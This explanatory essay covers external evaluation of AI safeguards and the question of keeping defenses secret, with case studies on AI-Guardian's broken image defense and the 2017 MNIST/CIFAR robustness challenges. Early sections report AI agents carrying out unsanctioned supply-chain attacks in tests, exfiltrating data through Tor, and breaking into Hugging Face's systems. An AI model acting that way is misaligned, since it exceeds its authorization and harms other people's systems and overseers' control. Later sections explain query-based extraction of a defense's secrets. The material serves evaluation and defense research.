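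Developers treat the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as a trusted tester, so it can switch off their cyber classifiers. It says this shows what a model can do, though under different conditions from those the public gets. It used this access to test GPT-6 Astra before release. UK AISI reports that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people's systems depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

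Nobody had authorized these attacks, so the test measured the model's own behavior, not its resistance to a jailbreak. Because the classifiers were off, the test shows how much depends on them but not how often they would have stopped an attack. To check a robustness claim, evaluators need to attack the complete system with its safeguards on, then switch off one layer at a time to see which layers stop the attacks.

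Outside tests of closed models often measure capability instead of robustness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 34. This result shows why a safeguard failure would matter, but not how likely one is.

Extended access also carries risks. On July 28, 2026, UK AISI's monitoring detected data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. The agent being tested had unrestricted internet access and no cyber classifiers. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes, but the incident supports the owners' argument that they can't give such access to everyone who asks.

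Some evaluators examine the owner's evidence instead of attacking the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. METR, a nonprofit, saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It tries to mark where nonpublic evidence influenced its conclusions. A review like this can reveal differences between what a company knows and what it tells the public, but it can't find attacks that nobody has tried.

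### The commitments of September 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Its principles for assessors also call for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense when evaluators find a working jailbreak, but the version they tested may no longer be in use by the time they publish.

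On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. They promised to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether their safety controls work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations over publication, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. The companies worried about losing trade secrets. Anthropic said that this account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Both companies choose who evaluates them.

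Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had begun work with access close to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers of access Anthropic created. Evaluators in the lowest tier need approval to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce published its own detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, as did Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

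| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
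| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

OpenAI's terms fall short of a pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Transluce states that its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program doesn't meet the pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual evaluators and chooses which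 employees they may talk to. OpenAI replied, in an NPR report reposted in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Limited access can leave evaluators without evidence they need. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. Reuters reports that the work grew to six days over three visits. The investigators received more complete records only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Evaluators can feel this pressure even if the company never asks for changes.

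Approval rights can also distort the published record. Suppose ten evaluators review a company's models, six of them favorably, and the company approves all six favorable reviews but only two of the other four. Readers see eight reviews, 75% of them favorable, although the true share is 60%. Nobody has shown that Anthropic does this, but readers can rule it out only if they know how many reviews took place. Transluce announced its assessment before starting it, so people would notice if no report appeared. Its unredacted findings also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may catch problems that the public can't see.

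The new programs have so far done little to check claims about jailbreaks. Apollo Research is looking for models that work against their developers, Transluce is reviewing alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training. METR's planned stress test of OpenAI's monitoring systems is closer to checking jailbreak claims, because METR will try to get past a defense. Anthropic's planned work with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, includes adversarial testing. Transluce's staff were due to begin only in early December, and Apollo Research's four months of work run into 2027.

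The accord's signatories met government officials on December 3 and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Auditors could make robustness claims much easier to check by publishing the hash of each system they attack, which safeguards were on, how many attempts they made and what share succeeded. Publishing this would not reveal the weights or how to repeat an attack.

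## Defenses kept secret on purpose

Some defenders withhold their code and weights because they think the defense works better when attackers know little about it. This reason can apply even to a model with no trade secrets or dangerous capabilities to protect. If an email provider published its spam filter, for example, any spammer could run a copy and rewrite a message until it passed.

### The case for secrecy

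Most defense papers assume a white-box attacker, but spammers and people trying to jailbreak a hosted language model rarely have the weights. White-box results may therefore understate how well a defense works in practice.

Keeping a spam filter secret also makes it harder to attack. Suppose a spammer needs 100,000 attempts to find a message that gets through, and the provider closes an account after 20 blocked messages. The spammer would need about 5,000 accounts. If the provider published the filter, the spammer could run the same search privately, perhaps overnight, and the provider would see only the message that works.

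Advocates of openness accept part of this argument. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which draws lessons from computer security for transparent AI, concedes that hiding how a system works helps protect it, but argues that making secrecy the main protection is risky and can create a false sense of security.

How much secrecy helps depends on how quickly attackers can learn the secret. One factor in the model from Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) is how much an attacker learns from each attack, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). A hidden alarm may catch a burglar who gets only one try. But an attacker can query an online classifier many times, and learns more from each query if the classifier returns a score for every label than if it returns only "blocked" or "allowed".

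### Kerckhoffs's principle

The usual reply comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Staff can leak a design, and an enemy can capture a machine and take it apart. An army can replace a leaked key and keep using the same machines, but if security depends on a secret algorithm, a leak forces the army to invent another and distribute it to everyone.

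In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to adversarial examples. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defense algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker can only send queries. A defender may keep a small amount of information secret, but only if the defender can replace it efficiently and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the model's output cannot meet them, because an attacker who knows roughly what the output should be can subtract that estimate from the actual output to recover the vector. A defense can meet both conditions and still not be robust, as happened with Xie and colleagues' random resizing.

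Trained weights fall somewhere between a cipher's key and its algorithm. The owner can replace them by training again, but this may protect less than replacing a stolen key in a good cipher, where the old key is useless against messages encrypted with the new one. Images that fool one classifier often fool another, so a new model trained on the same data may have many of the same weaknesses.

### Classifiers with secret keys

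Several teams have tried to build image defenses that follow Kerckhoffs's principle. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a defense with a public algorithm and a secret key. The attacker knows the architecture and the training and test data, and can see the classifier's output for any input. The paper explicitly excludes attackers who have the key. The threat model is clear, but readers can't tell how much robustness would remain if the key leaked.

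*Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) divides each image into blocks and uses a key to shuffle the pixels within every block. The *n* pixels in a block can be ordered in *n*! ways, which is about 21 trillion for a 4-by-4 block. That is too many keys to try through an online service, but an attacker only needs images that the model misclassifies, and images made with a different key might work.

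The defense's developers tested this by attacking it with random keys. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) goes further, reporting that its defense remained robust to attacks that combine 30 guessed keys or use a substitute model. Such tests are useful, but random guessing doesn't use anything the attacker could learn from the model's outputs. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledges that carefully designed adaptive attacks could bypass an earlier key-based defense, and proposes a new defense.

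### AI-Guardian

An attacker without the code and weights can query the defended model, attack a similar model and hope the results transfer, or do both. AI-Guardian, an image defense that Zhu, Zhang and Chen presented at IEEE S&P 2023, failed against an attack that did both.

AI-Guardian has a public classifier, *f*, and three secrets. A mask, *M*, marks which pixels to keep, a pattern, *Z*, fills in the others, and a permutation, *P*, swaps the labels. The defense changes each image *x* into

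$$t(x)=M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z$$

and returns

$$g(x)=P^{-1}\bigl(f(t(x))\bigr)$$

During training, *f* learns to label ordinary images correctly and to give transformed images the swapped labels. For example, it might label a transformed 3 as a 7, which the server would then turn back into a 3. An image that fools *f* directly shouldn't fool the whole system. Zhu and colleagues argued that the secrets were safe on the server because "attackers need to hack the server" to get them.

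Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, showed that an attacker could recover the defense's secrets by querying it. His attacker knows *f* and can see the defended model's scores, as the original threat model allows. To find the mask, he sent a blank image and then changed one pixel at a time. If the scores stayed exactly the same, the defense was overwriting that pixel. An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, so this took 785 queries.

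Carlini recovered the other two secrets without further queries. He worked out the label swaps from the public classifier, because its training had made an image unusually easy to push toward its swapped label. He then searched for the pattern that made the public classifier reproduce the scores he had already collected. He tested each of the three steps on 100 models he had trained with different secrets, and recovered the secret every time.

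A mask of this size has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible forms, or about 10²³⁶, so guessing it would be infeasible. But the number of possible keys doesn't measure how easily an attacker can recover the key from the model's answers. AI-Guardian also had no standard procedure for choosing a new key. Carlini objects that Zhu and colleagues never defined the set of possible transformations and only suggested trying different patterns.

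Carlini started with a copy of the defense that he had built from the paper's description. Zhu and colleagues later gave him their source code, and he ran the attack on their official models. With changes of up to 0.25 per pixel value, the attack produced the attacker's chosen label 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to zero. He also describes this as a fall in robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%, apparently counting as robust the images on which the targeted attack failed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the attack fooled their defense, discussed it with him and commented on drafts of his paper.

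If AI-Guardian had returned only labels and not scores, it would probably have been harder to break but still not secure. The search for the mask depends on tiny changes in the scores, so it would have been much harder. But Carlini also developed an attack that needed no queries, which he says worked well, though not as well as the main one.

Carlini's first successful method for recovering the pattern took hundreds of thousands of queries, and the improved version reused the 785 he had already sent. The number of queries in the first known attack on a secret defense is therefore a poor guide to how many the next attack will need. The human work required can also fall. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code under Carlini's direction, although he says he could have written it faster himself. Language models have become much better at programming since 2023, so secrecy that mainly gives attackers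 more programming to do now offers less protection than it did.

### Two challenges that withheld the weights

AI-Guardian was no more robust than an undefended model once its secrets were known. A model with real robustness loses less when its secrets are revealed, and two public contests from 2017 show roughly how much.

*MNIST challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) published the architecture and training code of an adversarially trained model but withheld its weights and the random seed. Contestants emailed altered versions of the 10,000 test images, and the organizers sent back the model's predictions. They stopped accepting black-box attacks on October 15, 2017, and released the weights four days later. The same team used this format in *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) and released the weights on December 10. In each contest, the black-box and white-box figures are for the same model.

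| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per pixel value | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Accuracy under the best attack before release | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| Accuracy under the best of the organizers' first white-box attacks | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| Lowest accuracy listed later | 88.00% (August 2021) | 44.71% (August 2018) |

The best MNIST attack left 724 images misclassified before the release and 1,200 after it. The final gap was about 5 percentage points on MNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10. Attackers had much more time after the release, but the organizers' own first white-box attacks already accounted for most of both gaps.

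The CIFAR-10 gap may exaggerate the value of secrecy. All four black-box entries are the organizers' own, dated July 12, 2017. The organizers had promised to list any attack that beat the existing ones, so either few outsiders tried or none did better. A more determined black-box attack might have brought accuracy well below 63.39%.

In January 2020, Croce entered the query-based Square Attack against the MNIST model. It left 88.25% accuracy, a quarter of a point above the lowest accuracy any attack achieved. Someone who could freely query the model and see its scores would have had little need for the weights. The 2017 contestants mostly lacked this access because they had to submit images by email.

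A weak white-box attack would have hidden the gap between white-box and black-box results. With 100 steps from a single starting point, the organizers' best projected gradient descent attack left 92.52% accuracy on MNIST, almost the same as the best black-box attack. With 50 restarts, it left 89.62%. A defender who compares black-box results with a weak white-box test could wrongly conclude that the defense doesn't depend on secrecy.

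### Stating an honest claim

Authors can legitimately claim robustness for a secret defense if they say exactly what the attacker lacks. For the MNIST model, the claim could be: "Attackers knew the architecture and training code but not the weights, and submitted images by email. The best attack in three and a half months left 92.76% accuracy. With the weights, the best known attack leaves 88.00%."

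The claim should state:

- what the attacker knows about the algorithm, the training data and the secret
- whether each answer reveals scores, a label or only a refusal
- how many queries the attackers made in total, and how many per input
- how long they worked and how experienced they were
- the accuracy of the same model when the attacker has the secret

A limit on queries per input can be misleading when the attacker can reuse a secret across inputs. The rules of AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018) allowed attacks 1,000 queries per sample, which makes sense when the attacker has to start again for every image. Against AI-Guardian, however, 785 queries revealed a mask that the attacker could then use on every image. An attacker allowed 1,000 queries on each of 200 images could use all 200,000 to extract a secret.

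Defenders can measure white-box robustness without publishing anything, because they have the secret. Their tests should include attacks that don't use gradients, since someone with the weights can run those too. Carlini had to explain this to SABRE's developers, who had called such attacks outside their threat model. An outside evaluator given the secret could then repeat the test.

Readers can use the white-box figure to see how much robustness a defense would lose if its secret leaked. Suppose two secret defenses both keep 90% accuracy against black-box attacks, but against white-box attacks one keeps 70% and the other 0%. They look equally good to an outsider with query access, but a single dishonest employee could make the second one worthless by leaking its secret.

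### Delayed release

Madry and colleagues' contests are also a good example of delayed release. The team committed to each secret checkpoint by publishing its hash, and announced when they would release the file. Researchers could first test black-box attacks fairly and then, after the release, find out how much the secrecy had mattered.

Release dates can slip. The CIFAR-10 announcement gave September 15 as the release date for the weights, but the organizers extended the deadline for attacks to October 15, and the weights came out almost two months after that. Nobody was relying on the model, so the delay did little harm. A company with a product to protect would have a stronger reason to keep postponing, so it should commit in advance to a latest release date.

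The natural time to release a deployed defense is after it has been replaced. For example, an email provider could switch to a new spam filter in March and publish the old one in June. Spammers could no longer use the old filter's exact weaknesses, and researchers could check the provider's claims about it, though too late to warn the people who had relied on it.

The main risk is that the new filter resembles the old one, so spammers can use the old filter to develop attacks that also work on the new one. In the MNIST contest, an attack that Tramèr built on three independently trained copies reduced the secret model's accuracy to 93.54%, close to the best black-box result. The provider can measure this risk before publishing the old filter by attacking it with full access and trying the successful messages on the new one. If many of them work, the new filter needs improvement anyway, because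 spammers may already have found the same weaknesses through queries.

### The safeguard classifiers of AI developers

AI developers face the same choice with safeguard classifiers such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The case for withholding them is fairly strong. Attackers with a copy could test jailbreaks without alerting the developer or losing an account. The developer can also replace a classifier without retraining the language model it protects, so its weights are more like a cryptographic key, which can be changed if it leaks, than most secrets in machine learning are.

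But classifier weights don't clearly meet the other condition, that queries must not reveal the secret. The four people who beat Anthropic's public contest in 2025 didn't have the weights. They only needed to find inputs the classifier missed, which didn't require extracting it. Withholding the weights may have slowed them, but the contest had no comparison group with access to the weights, so nobody can say by how much.

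*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) argues that language models used in security work violate Kerckhoffs's principle unless an organization builds them itself and fully understands them. This stretches the principle. Kerckhoffs required a system to stay secure if disclosed, and a developer can meet that requirement without disclosing the system. But customers can't tell whether a closed system meets it.

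*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* takes a more moderate position: security by transparency doesn't require publishing every detail. On that view, a developer could withhold its current classifier's weights and the score at which the classifier blocks a message, but publish how the classifier works, how outsiders attacked it and how well it withstood attackers who had the weights (white-box attacks). Anthropic has already published a description of its constitutional classifiers and the results of contests to break them. White-box results would add the most, because they would show how much of the protection depends on keeping the weights secret.
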